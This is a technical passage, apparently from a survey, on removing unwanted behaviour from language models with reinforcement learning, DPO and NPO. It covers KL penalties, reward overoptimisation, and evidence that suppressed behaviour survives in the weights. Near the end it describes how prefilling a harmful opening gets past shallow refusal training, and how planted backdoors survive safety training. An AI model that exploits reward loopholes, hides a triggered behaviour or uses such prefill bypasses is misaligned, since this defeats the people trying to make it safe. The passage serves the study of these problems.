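The first part of the gradient averages to zero over the policy's own samples because probabilities sum to 1. This leaves the gradient of KL(reference‖policy). The developer therefore sees an estimate of KL(policy‖reference) while the update reduces KL(reference‖policy), which penalises complete removal of a behaviour much more strongly. Faal and colleagues avoided this problem by subtracting the penalty from the reward.

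### Quark with and without the penalty

Lu and colleagues trained Quark with no KL term, with a sampled estimate of the term, and with the exact sum, then tested each version on the toxicity task's validation prompts.

| KL term | Toxicity probability | Average highest toxicity | Perplexity | Distinct word pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.031 | 0.192 | 13.29 | 0.79 |
| Sampled | 0.038 | 0.194 | 13.86 | 0.80 |
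| Exact | 0.035 | 0.194 | 12.72 | 0.79 |

The exact penalty made the text slightly more fluent and slightly more toxic. The sampled penalty made it less fluent and more toxic than no penalty did, which Lu and colleagues attribute to noise in the estimate. The results have no error bars, so the differences in toxicity could be due to chance.

Removing the KL penalty raised perplexity by just 0.57, whereas training only on the best quantile, with the penalty still in place, raised it by 9.2. Quark stays fluent mainly because it trains on its own samples from all quantiles. The researchers searched values of the penalty coefficient β between 0 and 0.3 and chose a weaker penalty of 0.01 for repetition.

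### What the optimum leaves unchanged

In $p^*$, two outputs with the same reward get the same multiplier, so their relative odds stay as they were in the reference model. This preserves fluency, because training doesn't favour one acceptable sentence over another. Korbak and colleagues don't discuss how preserving these odds affects the removal of a behaviour, but two consequences follow from their formula.

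The first concerns answers that have already gone wrong. Let $h$ be the beginning of an answer and $z$ a possible continuation, and suppose that every continuation of $h$ earns the same reward $c$. Then

$$p^*(z\mid h)=\frac{p_0(hz)\,e^{c/\beta}}{\sum_{z'}p_0(hz')\,e^{c/\beta}}=p_0(z\mid h)$$

If the beginning of an answer already fixes its reward, the optimal policy continues exactly as the original model would. Under PURGE's word list, an answer that already contains "*Carrie*" scores 0 whatever comes next. The optimal policy rarely writes that title, but if a user supplies the opening "Stephen King's first novel was *Carrie*, which", it continues as the original model would. This holds for every value of β and for both directions of the KL penalty.

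This fits Xu and colleagues' finding that RULE hardly changes a model's predictions after the first token of a name. To change how a model continues after a bad beginning, the reward has to differ between continuations. PEARL, He and colleagues' variant of GRPO, does this by starting some rollouts partway through recorded bad answers and scoring only what the model adds.

The second consequence is that loopholes in the reward can survive training. Suppose the original model answers the question about King's first novel by naming it 90% of the time, by hinting at the plot 8% of the time and by talking about horror fiction in general 2% of the time. A reward based on a word list scores the last two kinds of answer equally. As β falls, the answers that name the novel disappear, but the hints remain four times as common as the general answers, so about 80% of the final answers still give the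 novel away. Changing that ratio requires a different reward or a different reference model, since lowering β further has no effect on it.

### Why real training ends up elsewhere

The formula describes a policy that can represent any distribution and has unlimited training. In practice, training adjusts weights that all outputs share, so making one answer less likely also changes others. The network may also be unable to represent the ideal distribution.

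The training signal fades as the unwanted answer becomes rare in the samples, so training is likely to stall while the answer is still much more common than the formula predicts. With β = 0.1, the formula gives a rate of one in 88,000 for the answer in the example, or about one in every 11,000 groups of eight. RULE's second stage also lasts only 20 update steps, too few to assume that the policy has reached any optimum.

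GRPO also changes the balance between reward and penalty during training, because it divides rewards by their standard deviation within the group but does not rescale the penalty. When 1% of answers are unwanted, the standard deviation is about 0.1, so a reward gap of 1 becomes 10, as if β were ten times smaller. This strengthens the push against rare failures, but only in the few groups that contain one. The same β can therefore have different effects in PPO and GRPO, so we can learn little about how conservative two methods are by comparing their published coefficients.

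### Which model to stay close to

The choice of reference model can matter more than β. For example, a model might reveal a forbidden fact 99% of the time, and a warm start might lower this to 80%. Disclosure earns a reward of 0, any other answer earns 1, β is 0.5, and the penalty is KL(policy ‖ reference). The table shows how often the optimal policy reveals the fact.

| Reference model | Disclosure at the optimum |
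|---|---|
| Original model | 93% |
| Warm-started model | 35% |
| Reset at the start of each of five rounds, beginning with the original | 0.4% |

Quark uses the original model as the reference for its KL penalty. This preserves that model's abilities most directly, but it also preserves an unwanted behaviour that the model almost always shows.

Zhang and colleagues chose the warm-started model as the reference for RULE's KL penalty so that the penalty would preserve its ability to refuse. But the penalty also preserves that model's mistakes, such as refusing permitted questions, which makes them harder to correct by training on boundary questions. Their experiment without a warm start doesn't show how much the choice of reference contributed, because it also changed the model that reinforcement learning started from.

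PURGE copies the current policy into the reference at the start of each outer round. If every round reached its optimum, $n$ rounds would multiply the original probabilities by $e^{nr/\beta}$, which is equivalent to dividing β by $n$. The penalty therefore limits how far the policy moves in each round, but not in total. This helps against persistent behaviour, but damage to other abilities can also build up, because each new reference includes the damage from earlier rounds.

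The reference model also determines which of several equally rewarded answers becomes common. In the example about King's novel, a warm start like that of Balbastre and colleagues might make general answers four times as common as hints. The final result would then be about 20% hints instead of 80%.

### When more reward makes the model worse

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, studied what happens as a policy moves further from its starting point to optimise an imperfect reward. Measuring true quality at every step would have required a huge number of human judgements, so they used a "gold" reward model in place of human judges. They trained proxy reward models on its labels and optimised policies against the proxies. The gold score at first rose along with the proxy score, then fell while the proxy score kept rising. They call the second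 phase overoptimisation.

For reinforcement learning, a simple curve describes the gold score:

$$R(d)=d\,(a-b\ln d),\qquad d=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(\text{policy}\,\|\,\text{reference})}$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ depend on the proxy's size and training data. Setting the derivative to zero shows that the true score peaks at $d=e^{a/b-1}$, and it falls back to its starting value at $d=e^{a/b}$. The KL divergence at the peak is only 1/e², or about 14%, of the divergence at which the gain is gone. A developer who watches only the proxy score can't detect the peak.

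The same curve fits methods that train directly on recorded preferences. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's preferences in place of a gold model and found that the curve fit with half the error of a quadratic in KL. A quadratic in $d$ did about as well, so the curve's exact shape is less certain than its rise and fall. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that Gao and colleagues varied the amount of preference data but found no explicit law for its effect. Nobody can therefore use the curve to calculate in advance a safe KL for a new unlearning reward.

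*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) reports that, at the same KL distance, an explicit KL penalty produced more proxy reward but no more true reward. This suggests that a stronger penalty does not cure overoptimisation. In practice, a penalty often achieved little more than stopping training at a chosen KL. Both approaches need an independent measure of quality to find the stopping point, such as the separate audit by Balbastre and colleagues.

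### Reward errors with heavy tails

Even a tiny divergence sometimes gives no protection. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) write the measured reward as the true value of an output plus an error. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. Their results depend on how often the original model produces outputs with enormous errors. An error distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of an error above $t$ falls more slowly than any exponential function of $t$.

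Suppose the original model's rewards have a heavy tail, with a probability of 1/t³ that a reward exceeds $t$. Rewards above 1,000 then occur once in a billion outputs. A policy that produces them once in a thousand outputs raises its average reward by about 1 or more, with a KL divergence of only 0.013 nats from the original model. If it instead produces rewards above a million once in a million outputs, it gains at least as much with a divergence of 0.00003 nats. By producing rarer outputs with higher rewards, a policy can reach any average reward with almost no KL divergence. Almost all its outputs are the same as before, and the rest are worthless outputs with huge scores. With an exponential tail, where the probability is $e^{-t}$, the same gain requires a divergence of about 1 nat at either threshold.

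The formula for the optimum does not apply in the heavy-tailed case because $Z$, the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ under the original model, becomes infinite. Kwa and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion when errors are light-tailed and independent of true value. Weakening the penalty then makes the true value grow without limit, if there is no limit on how good an output can be. Their printed proof appears to assume its conclusion, but the result follows from the formula if $Z$ stays finite. The factor $e^{r/\beta}$ splits into one factor for the error and one for the true value, so optimisation raises both.

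They then looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and one with 7 billion. Scores for 16,000 texts from Llama 7B-chat followed an approximately normal distribution, which has light tails. They also searched for token sequences that the larger reward model would wrongly score highly. Using the best sequence 1% of the time would add 13.35 nats of KL divergence and raise the average reward by only about 0.026, so in practice this is not a workable way to get a high score. A more powerful search might find better sequences.

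The catastrophic case requires rewards with no upper limit. Rewards from word lists, refusal detectors, rubrics and toxicity scores all lie between 0 and 1, so most of the unlearning methods described so far are safe from it. They are still vulnerable to ordinary reward gaming, in which the reward's errors are related to true quality. Kwa and colleagues think such a relationship explains why Gao and colleagues saw quality fall even though reward models seem to have light tails. A refusal that a detector mistakes for an answer fits this account, because the same wording produces its score and makes it unhelpful.

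### Small drift and what it means for forgetting

Reinforcement learning tends to keep a model close to the original even without a KL penalty. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained Qwen2.5 3B on mathematics, science questions and the use of software tools. They compared SFT with GRPO, using a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, with no KL term. For each method, they trained dozens of models with different settings and measured how much performance each had lost on unrelated tests. When models did equally well on the new task, those trained with GRPO had lost much less.

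To find out why, they built a small experiment in which a network labels images of digits. Any even digit counts as correct for an image of an even number, so many different policies achieve perfect accuracy. The loss of earlier skills closely followed KL(original‖trained), measured on the new task. A curve based on this divergence alone explained 96% of the variation in that loss in the small experiment and 71% in the language models. In the small experiment, KL(trained‖original) explained 93%, while measures of how far the weights had moved explained at most 58%.

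Two further tests support their explanation. In the first, the researchers calculated the perfect labelling closest to the original network and used it for SFT, which preserved old skills better than reinforcement learning did. In the second, they compared methods that train on the model's own samples with methods that use recorded answers. Training only on the model's own correct answers worked much like GRPO, whereas a method that used recorded good and bad answers behaved like SFT. This comparison suggests that the advantage of reinforcement learning comes from on-policy sampling, although another group had credited its use of bad answers.

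Shenfeld and colleagues also prove that, under idealised conditions and with a reward of 0 or 1, a policy gradient converges to the fully successful policy with the smallest KL(policy‖original). If the policy can take any form, this is the filtered model from the beginning of the section, which keeps the relative odds of all acceptable outputs. Training therefore favours small changes even without the penalty. The proof assumes that the set of possible policies is more regular than a real network's, and the experiments use models of at most 7 billion parameters.

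The "forgetting" in these experiments is accidental damage, which unlearning should also avoid. Developers want a small change when removing a behaviour such as flattery, because the model should keep its knowledge, but the same tendency towards small changes is a drawback when they want to remove a dangerous fact. If refusing, hinting and losing the fact all earn full reward, training tends to produce whichever is closest to what the model already does, and that is unlikely to be losing the fact.

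In unlearning, successful suppression also raises KL(original‖trained), so a high value is not necessarily a sign of accidental damage. In the 20% example, lowering β from 0.5 to 0.1 raises this divergence from 0.21 to 1.78 nats, although the relative odds of all the acceptable answers stay the same. A developer should therefore measure it on prompts where the behaviour should not change. A low value there suggests that the model's other abilities are intact, but doesn't show whether the unwanted behaviour is gone from the weights. The closest policy that satisfies the reward may differ from the original only at the point where an answer first goes wrong, and a little further training could reverse that difference.

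## Training on recorded answers with DPO and NPO

Quark, PPO and GRPO need fresh answers from the model throughout training, which takes a lot of computation. A developer who already has examples of bad answers can train on those instead to lower their probability directly. Gradient ascent and negative preference optimisation (NPO) use only bad answers, while direct preference optimisation (DPO) pairs each bad answer with a good one.

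### Gradient ascent has no floor

Ordinary training minimises −ln p, where p is the probability that the model gives to a recorded answer. Gradient ascent reverses the sign and minimises

$$L_{\mathrm{GA}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[\ln p_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

where the average runs over the prompts and answers in the forget set. The ordinary loss stops at zero, when p reaches 1, but ln p has no lowest value. Cutting an answer's probability from one in a thousand to one in a million improves the loss by 6.9, exactly as much as cutting it from certainty to one in a thousand.

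Gradient ascent also pushes harder on a token as the token becomes less likely. For each possible next token, the network computes a score called a logit, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities that add up to 1. The derivative of ln p with respect to the token's own logit is 1 − p, where p is the token's probability. A token with a probability of 0.9 therefore gets a push of 0.1, and one with a probability of 0.01 gets a push of 0.99. In on-policy training, the average push on an answer instead shrinks as the answer becomes rare.

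Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, measured the damage from gradient ascent on TOFU, the benchmark about invented authors, with Llama 2 7B. When the model had to forget 1% of the 200 authors, its match to a model trained without them was best at the sixth update and then worsened sharply. With larger forget sets, the model never came close and ended up writing gibberish. Stopping early would help, but the researchers found no pattern in when to stop.

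A careless evaluation can miss the collapse. In *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) applied gradient ascent to a one-billion-parameter Llama model, then asked it about the professions of an author's parents. It repeated the word "always" until the output ended. This answer scored zero, which counts as perfect, on all three of TOFU's forgetting measures.

### DPO and the implicit reward

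DPO starts from the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, in which training multiplies each answer's original probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and divides by $Z$. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, solve this formula for the reward:

$$r(x,y)=\beta\ln\frac{p^*(y\mid x)}{p_0(y\mid x)}+\beta\ln Z(x)$$

$Z$ would be very expensive to compute, but it depends only on the prompt. When people compare two answers to the same prompt, only the difference in reward matters, and $Z$ cancels. Rafailov and colleagues put this difference into the formula that reward models use for human preferences and replace $p^*$ with the policy they are training. The loss is

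$$L_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\theta)=-\mathbb{E}\big[\ln\sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_w)-\hat r(x,y_l)\big)\big],\qquad \hat r(x,y)=\beta\ln\frac{p_\theta(y\mid x)}{p_0(y\mid x)}$$

where $y_w$ is the preferred answer, $y_l$ the rejected one and $\sigma(t)=1/(1+e^{-t})$. The quantity $\hat r$ is the implicit reward. It is zero for every answer before training, and with β = 0.1 it drops to −0.23 for an answer that has become ten times less likely. The developer needs no separate reward model and no rollouts during training.

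Each DPO update raises the log-probability of the good answer $y_w$ and lowers that of the bad answer $y_l$. It multiplies both changes by $\sigma(\hat r(x,y_l)-\hat r(x,y_w))$, which is close to 1 when the implicit reward strongly favours the bad answer and close to 0 when it strongly favours the good one. When Rafailov and colleagues left this weight out, the model could degenerate. With it, DPO did at least as well as PPO on their tasks. GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries of forum posts to human-written ones about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO's.

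DPO's equivalence with KL-penalised reinforcement learning is incomplete in a way that matters for unlearning. The KL penalty covers everything the model might write, but the DPO loss contains only the probabilities of recorded answers, so nothing in it keeps the probabilities of other answers close to those of the reference model.

### NPO: keeping only the negative half

Someone who wants a model to forget a text usually has the text but no agreed replacement. Zhang and colleagues therefore drop the preferred answer from DPO and rescale what is left:

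$$L_{\mathrm{NPO}}(\theta)=\frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\ln\left(1+\Big(\frac{p_\theta(y\mid x)}{p_0(y\mid x)}\Big)^{\beta}\right)\right]$$

This loss has a floor of zero. Its gradient is the gradient of $\ln p_\theta(y\mid x)$, as in gradient ascent, multiplied by the weight

$$W=\frac{2\,p_\theta(y\mid x)^\beta}{p_\theta(y\mid x)^\beta+p_0(y\mid x)^\beta}$$

Before training, W is 1, so the first update is the same as in gradient ascent. For a bad answer of 20 tokens and β = 0.1, W falls to 0.4 once every token is half as likely as before, which makes the whole answer about a million times less likely. When every token is a tenth as likely as before, W is 0.02 and the answer has almost no influence on the update. A larger β makes W fall sooner. As β approaches zero, W stays near 1 and NPO turns into gradient ascent.

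Zhang and colleagues prove that, in a simple logistic model, gradient ascent moves the weights a distance proportional to the number of steps, while NPO moves them a distance that grows only with the logarithm of that number. Taking a hundred times as many steps would move the weights about a hundred times as far under gradient ascent, but would add only a roughly fixed distance under NPO.

NPO was a clear advance on TOFU in 2024. The researchers measured forgetting with a statistical test that compares the treated model with one trained without the forgotten authors, and they counted a p-value above 0.05 as meaningful forgetting. When the model had to forget 10% of the authors, no earlier method passed. NPO combined with ordinary training on the retain set passed and kept most of the model's other abilities. With more weight on the retain set, the combination also passed when the model had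 to forget 50% and 90% of the authors.

The test is fairly easy to pass, though, because a p-value above 0.05 doesn't rule out a difference. For the main comparison, the researchers also took each method's results from the epoch with its best forgetting score, which a developer couldn't identify without a retrained model.

Training on the retain set improved both forgetting and general ability, up to a point. Zhang and colleagues suspect the retained examples preserve the form of a normal answer while NPO removes the particular facts, so the model writes fluent sentences with wrong details. If so, the retain set provides guidance on what to write instead, which the NPO loss lacks.

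### Where the probability goes

NPO makes a recorded answer less likely without specifying a replacement. *Extracting Forgotten Prompts from Targeted Unlearned Models* (2026) describes this as convenient because nobody has to write a preferred answer. Since probabilities add up to 1, the probability that the recorded answer loses must go to other answers, and much of it goes to those the model already favours. In Tang and Khanna's experiments on deception, for instance, the new answers dropped only the false claim and kept the flattering tone.

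The softmax function makes this worse once the bad answer is rare. Suppose a partly treated model names Stephen King's first novel 1% of the time, hints at its plot 66% of the time and discusses horror fiction in general 33% of the time. If, for simplicity, each answer is a single token with its own logit, a gradient-ascent step of size 1 lowers the title's logit by 0.99 and raises the other two by their own probabilities, 0.66 and 0.33. The title drops to 0.2% and the hint rises to 73%. The general answer, the only one that reveals nothing about the novel, drops to 26%, although no training example penalized it.

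Researchers call this the squeezing effect. According to *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025), it grows stronger as the penalised answer becomes less likely. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) therefore weakens the update only for rejected answers that are already very unlikely, because the others still provide useful information. NPO's fading weight helps in a similar way, but it can't prevent the earlier shift from the recorded answer to a paraphrase.

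Li and colleagues found such paraphrases after NPO. When asked which language an invented author writes in, the original model said that she typically writes her books in English to reach a global audience. The treated model said, "She mainly writes in English." The probability of the original sentence had dropped from 0.98 to 0.06 and the word overlap from 1.00 to 0.20, which are usually taken as signs of successful forgetting. A model that had never heard of the author might also guess English, so the answer doesn't prove that the treated model remembered the fact. But the example does show that a low probability for one sentence is little evidence that a model has forgotten the fact it states.

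Continued training can move probability further from the model's original choice of token. In *ReLearn* (2025), NPO first made the model's second choice of token its top choice, which could still disclose something sensitive. Gradient ascent went further, suppressing the high-ranking tokens one after another until the probability was spread over random ones. This helps explain why NPO tends to produce paraphrases and gradient ascent tends to produce gibberish.

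Li and colleagues address this by suppressing the model's own confident answers as well as the recorded ones. One version samples whole answers and adds them to the forget set, and the other penalises the tokens that the model currently rates highest. They report better results than earlier methods on three benchmarks. The first version samples from the model, as reinforcement learning does, but it has no reward, so it treats whatever the model confidently writes as unwanted, even a good refusal.

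DPO trains on a good answer as well as a bad one, but its loss depends only on the margin between them. If the good answer's probability falls from 40% to 10% and the bad answer's falls from 20% to 1%, the ratio between them rises from 2 to 10 and the loss decreases. The remaining 89% of the probability is now on answers that were not recorded.

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) produced this failure in *Unintentional Unalignment* with a single prompt and one-word answers. They trained OLMo-1B, a small open model, to prefer "No" to "Never". The probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, averaged over ten runs, and "Yes" was among the words whose probability rose most. The model represents each word as a list of numbers, and the update moves along the difference between the lists for the preferred and rejected words. "No" and "Never" have much in common, so the subtraction cancels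 most of what makes them negative. What remains can point towards a word with the opposite meaning.

The same thing happened in a more realistic test, where Razin and colleagues used DPO to train Llama 3 8B to refuse unsafe requests and its refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. Leaving out the pairs whose two answers had the most similar internal representations prevented the drop, and worked better than adding an SFT term for the good answers. In unlearning, pairs that differ only in the unwanted behaviour may therefore be the most likely to backfire, even though they look like the cleanest examples.

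On-policy training can correct such shifts because it also scores what the model says in place of the original answer. If the model starts paraphrasing the forbidden fact, the paraphrases appear in the next batch of rollouts, and a reward that recognises them makes them less likely. A reward based on a word list would miss them, so the advantage depends on the quality of the reward.

Sampling does not eliminate squeezing either. *SPS* (2026) shows that squeezing also occurs in reinforcement learning when an update penalises a very unlikely answer. GRPO scales rewards within each group, which makes the penalty for a rare failure especially large.

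### Unlearning a behaviour before it appears

*Behavioral Couplings*, from October 2026, used NPO on a behaviour that the model did not yet show. For each of three invented characters, the researchers separately trained Qwen3.5-9B on 1,000 documents about the character, who had two unrelated traits, mixed with an equal amount of ordinary web text. Afterwards the model showed the traits almost never, if at all. They then fine-tuned it on 1,000 questions and answers that displayed only the first trait, and the second also appeared in 49% to 93% of answers, depending on the character. Without the documents, the same fine-tuning never brought out the second trait.

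To prevent this, the researchers inserted a round of NPO between the two stages. Gemini 3.5 Flash, a Google model, wrote 1,000 question-and-answer pairs that displayed the second trait, and these formed the forget set. The treatment was light, with β = 0.1 and 50 updates of 16 examples each, which is less than one pass through the data. Then came the same fine-tuning on the first trait, with these results:

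| Character | First trait (fine-tuned) | Second trait (unlearned) | First trait afterwards | Second trait afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acaciawl | Prefers owls | Prefers acacia trees | 98% | 0% |
| Quanquer | Is interested in quantum research | Wants to conquer humanity | 99% | 0% |
| Ducky | Explains science like a rubber duck | Discourages human friendships | 100% | 0% |

The model learned the first trait, but the second did not emerge for any character. Each figure comes from 100 answers to ten questions, so a low rate could have gone unnoticed. If the true rate were 1%, there would be more than a one-in-three chance of seeing no cases in 100 independent answers. The judge counted only clear displays of the trait, so an evasive or garbled answer would have lowered the rate as much as a sensible one. The fine-tuning never included the second trait, so the result doesn't show how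 quickly direct training would bring it back.

The researchers call the experiment a proof of principle because a developer has to know about the second trait beforehand. If the developer does know, recorded answers have an advantage. Before the final fine-tuning, the model's rate for the second trait was 0%, so PPO or GRPO would have had nothing to penalise in ordinary rollouts. A developer could get samples by instructing the model to show the first trait, which brought out the second in 45% to 56% of answers on average, but that also requires knowing that the two traits are linked.

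### Recorded answers or sampling

Recorded answers suit a target that a developer can write down, such as a leaked document or a particular false claim. They also work when the bad answer is too rare to sample, or when good answers are so rare that reinforcement learning would have almost none to reward at the start. Training takes less compute because the model doesn't have to generate answers, and the data stay the same from one run to the next, which makes problems easier to reproduce. If a suitable good answer exists, DPO can use it, but the developer should check that the good answer's probability rises, not just its margin over the bad answer.

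Sampling is better for behaviour that can take many forms, such as flattery, provided that a reward can detect it in new wording. It also tends to damage the model's other skills less, as in Shenfeld and colleagues' experiments.

A developer can also combine the two approaches. Rafailov and colleagues' recipe begins by sampling two answers per prompt from the reference model and asking people which is better. These pairs become outdated as training changes the model, but a developer can stop after a short round of DPO, sample new pairs from the current model and ask people to judge those. Any paraphrase that has replaced the original bad answer can then appear among the rejected answers in the next round.

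## Signs that the behaviour is still in the model

A behaviour can disappear from a model's answers while the weights that produced it stay almost the same. Researchers can look for what is left without further training, either by examining the weights or by testing the model in situations that the unlearning did not cover.

### Toxic neurons in GPT-2

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, used DPO to make GPT-2 medium less toxic and then looked for the source of the change. This model represents each token of a text as a list of 1,024 numbers, which we can call its state. Each of the model's 24 layers adds something to the state, and the final state determines the probabilities for the next token. Much of what a layer adds comes from its 4,096 neurons:

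$$\text{addition to the state}=\sum_{i=1}^{4096} m_i v_i,\qquad m_i=g(k_i\cdot x)$$

Here $x$ is the current state, and the key $k_i$ and value vector $v_i$ are weights of neuron $i$. The function $g$ leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and maps most negative ones to near zero. A neuron therefore becomes active when the state resembles its key, and then adds its value vector, which makes certain tokens more likely.

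To find the neurons that promote toxic text, the researchers trained a linear probe, a classifier that takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the final state. They used 561,808 online comments labelled toxic or non-toxic, and the probe classified 94% of held-out comments correctly. Its weights define a direction associated with toxicity, and the researchers selected the 128 neurons whose value vectors were closest to that direction. One promotes swearwords, and another promotes words like "idiots", "stupid" and "smug". Subtracting the swearword neuron's value vector from the final state lowered the toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.305 on 1,199 prompts that tend to draw very toxic text, so the direction affects what the model writes.

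For DPO, Lee and colleagues paired ordinary continuations of Wikipedia sentences with toxic ones. The training lowered the toxicity score to 0.208, but the toxic neurons remained. All the model's weights, including these neurons' keys and value vectors, had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with their originals, where 1 means the same direction. Many tiny changes in earlier layers had together shifted the state so that it matched the toxic neurons' keys less closely. Lee and colleagues conclude that DPO bypassed the ability to write toxic text rather than removing it.

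After DPO training, multiplying the keys of seven toxic neurons by ten raised the model's toxicity score to 0.458, about where it had been before DPO. Fluency did not change.

Their explanation is that larger keys widen the range of states that activate the neurons. But they define a neuron as active when $k_i\cdot x$ is positive, and multiplying the keys by ten cannot change the sign. It can strengthen a weak response. With GPT-2's version of $g$, increasing the product from 0.2 to 2 raises the activation about 17-fold, from 0.12 to 1.95. The neurons were presumably still slightly active after DPO.

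The close match between 0.458 and 0.453 is also weaker evidence than it looks, because a different multiplier would probably have given a different score. Strengthening neurons that promote swearwords might make any model swear more, and applying the same change to the original GPT-2 would show how large that effect is.

The experiment shows that DPO did not erase these neurons. Their survival is weaker evidence that the *behaviour* survives, because a model may need the same neurons to understand or recognise an insult. In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, models trained on fewer examples of toxic text were worse at identifying it.

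### A change spread over the whole network

Lee later co-wrote *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (Yang, Sondej and colleagues, 2024), which found the original account incomplete. The group repeated the DPO training on four models, then ran each original model with its 256 most toxic neurons fixed at their average activation after DPO. If DPO worked mainly by reducing the activation of toxic neurons, this change alone should have produced most of the drop in toxicity.

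| Model | Toxicity before DPO | After DPO | Original with toxic neurons adjusted | Share of DPO's effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 0.545 | 0.210 | 0.465 | 24% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.488 | 0.245 | 0.482 | 2.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.507 | 0.191 | 0.455 | 16.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.496 | 0.241 | 0.488 | 3% |

Fixing a neuron at its average hides what it does on particular words, so the method may understate the importance of neurons that respond only to a few words. Still, correcting for this seems unlikely to raise the 3% to most of the effect.

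The rest came from small shifts in the activations of nearly all neurons. After DPO, a little over half the neurons pushed the state less towards toxicity than before, and the others pushed it more. When Yang and colleagues adjusted only the first group, the drop in toxicity was 85% to 121% of the drop under DPO. A large effect was to be expected, since they had left out the neurons that pushed the other way.

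Deleting the toxic neurons would not finish removing the behaviour, at least in the two models where they account for about 3% of DPO's effect. But the new account gives no reason to think that DPO itself removes the behaviour. After DPO, the value vectors in all four models still had a cosine similarity of 0.99 with the originals. Yang and colleagues also matched or beat DPO's reduction in toxicity by adjusting activations at runtime, without changing any weights, so similar adjustments could presumably cancel that reduction.

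The detailed evidence about weights comes mostly from DPO, and it is an open question whether PPO and GRPO bypass a behaviour in the same way. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) examined ten models and seven algorithms, including these three. Training changed only 5% to 30% of the parameters, scattered through nearly every part of the network. Old behaviour could survive with so many parameters unchanged, but the result doesn't show that it did, because even 5% of an 8-billion-parameter model is 400 million weights, and counting them doesn't show what they do.

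Lee and colleagues suspect that DPO changes the weights so little because of the KL term in its training objective. That may not be the only reason, since Shenfeld and colleagues used GRPO without a KL term and the models' predictions still stayed close to the original model's.

### The first few words of an answer

A small change in the weights can have a large effect if it acts at the start of an answer. Qi, Panda and colleagues gave 330 harmful requests to the chat versions of Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024). Llama's answers began with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time, and Gemma's began with "I am unable" 96.7% of the time.

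Without safety training, the Llama base model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests and the Gemma base model to 85.4%. When the researchers started the answers with "I apologize, but I cannot", these rates dropped to 2.1% and 1.0%. The base models had already learned from ordinary text how a refusal continues. Safety training could therefore make a model look safe just by making this opening more likely.

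To see whether it had done more than that, the researchers took a harmful answer $y$ to each request $x$ and compared the two versions' predictions at every position $k$:

$$D_k=\mathrm{KL}\big(p_{\text{chat}}(\cdot\mid x,y_{<k})\,\|\,p_{\text{base}}(\cdot\mid x,y_{<k})\big)$$

At position 1 the model's input is only the request, and by position 50 it also includes 49 tokens of the harmful answer. The divergence was far higher over the first few tokens than later. Some of this decline might occur with any pair of models, since text becomes easier to predict once it is under way. But the researchers' interpretation fits how the chat models behaved when the researchers supplied more of the harmful answer, as the share of harmful completions rose quickly from near zero to over 50%.

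Qi and colleagues attribute the pattern to how developers train these models. In reinforcement learning, the reward depends only on what the model writes. Once nearly every answer opens with a refusal, harmful openings almost never occur in the rollouts, so training almost never penalises what follows them. If one does occur and every continuation earns the same low reward, the optimal policy under a KL penalty continues it as the original model would. SFT has a similar gap because people who write example answers don't begin to help and then refuse.

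This one cause explains several weaknesses. Anything that gets the model past its usual opening, including an unlucky random sample, can lead to an answer much like the base model's. Harmful fine-tuning also changes the model most at the first tokens. RULE's effect on forgotten names was similarly shallow.

The findings show that safety training had not made harmful text unlikely throughout an answer in these two models. We can't tell from them how much of the shallowness came from reinforcement learning, because chat models also go through supervised fine-tuning. Both models are small and old by current standards.

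How far into an answer the change reaches depends on the training. Qi and colleagues added training examples in which an answer begins harmfully and then turns into a refusal. This produced larger differences at later positions and better resistance to attacks. PEARL, from He and colleagues, applies the same idea to reinforcement learning. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) used a staged form of DPO and measured how strongly it suppressed each token of 200 unsafe answers. Total suppression was about three times that of standard DPO in all three models tested. Between positions 20 and 100, average suppression was 9.0 on the paper's scale, compared with 3.3 for standard DPO.

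The 3.3 for standard DPO is well above zero, so even ordinary training can affect more than the opening of an answer. A model that gives recorded answers a low probability may still produce paraphrases of them, as the experiments with NPO showed. But in a more direct test, where an answer had already begun badly, the models trained in stages also resisted the unwanted behaviour better.

There is also evidence that a model can recognise harm in an answer it continues to write. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) examined models' internal states at different points in harmful answers. The signal of harm was weak at the answer's own tokens. But when the researchers inserted the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn, a linear classifier could tell harmful answers from harmless ones, more easily as the answers grew longer. The information needed for a late refusal is therefore present, although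 the model doesn't act on it without help.

### Behaviour behind a trigger

A model may also behave well in one context and badly in another. Researchers can cause this deliberately with a backdoor, which makes a model misbehave only when the prompt contains a particular trigger. *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger et al., 2024) reported that such backdoors could survive safety training, including reinforcement learning.

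If the trigger never appears in the training prompts, the rollouts contain no bad behaviour for the reward to penalise. A planted backdoor that survives reinforcement learning shows that a model can behave well after this training and still have the bad behaviour. It doesn't show how often ordinary training creates such a backdoor.

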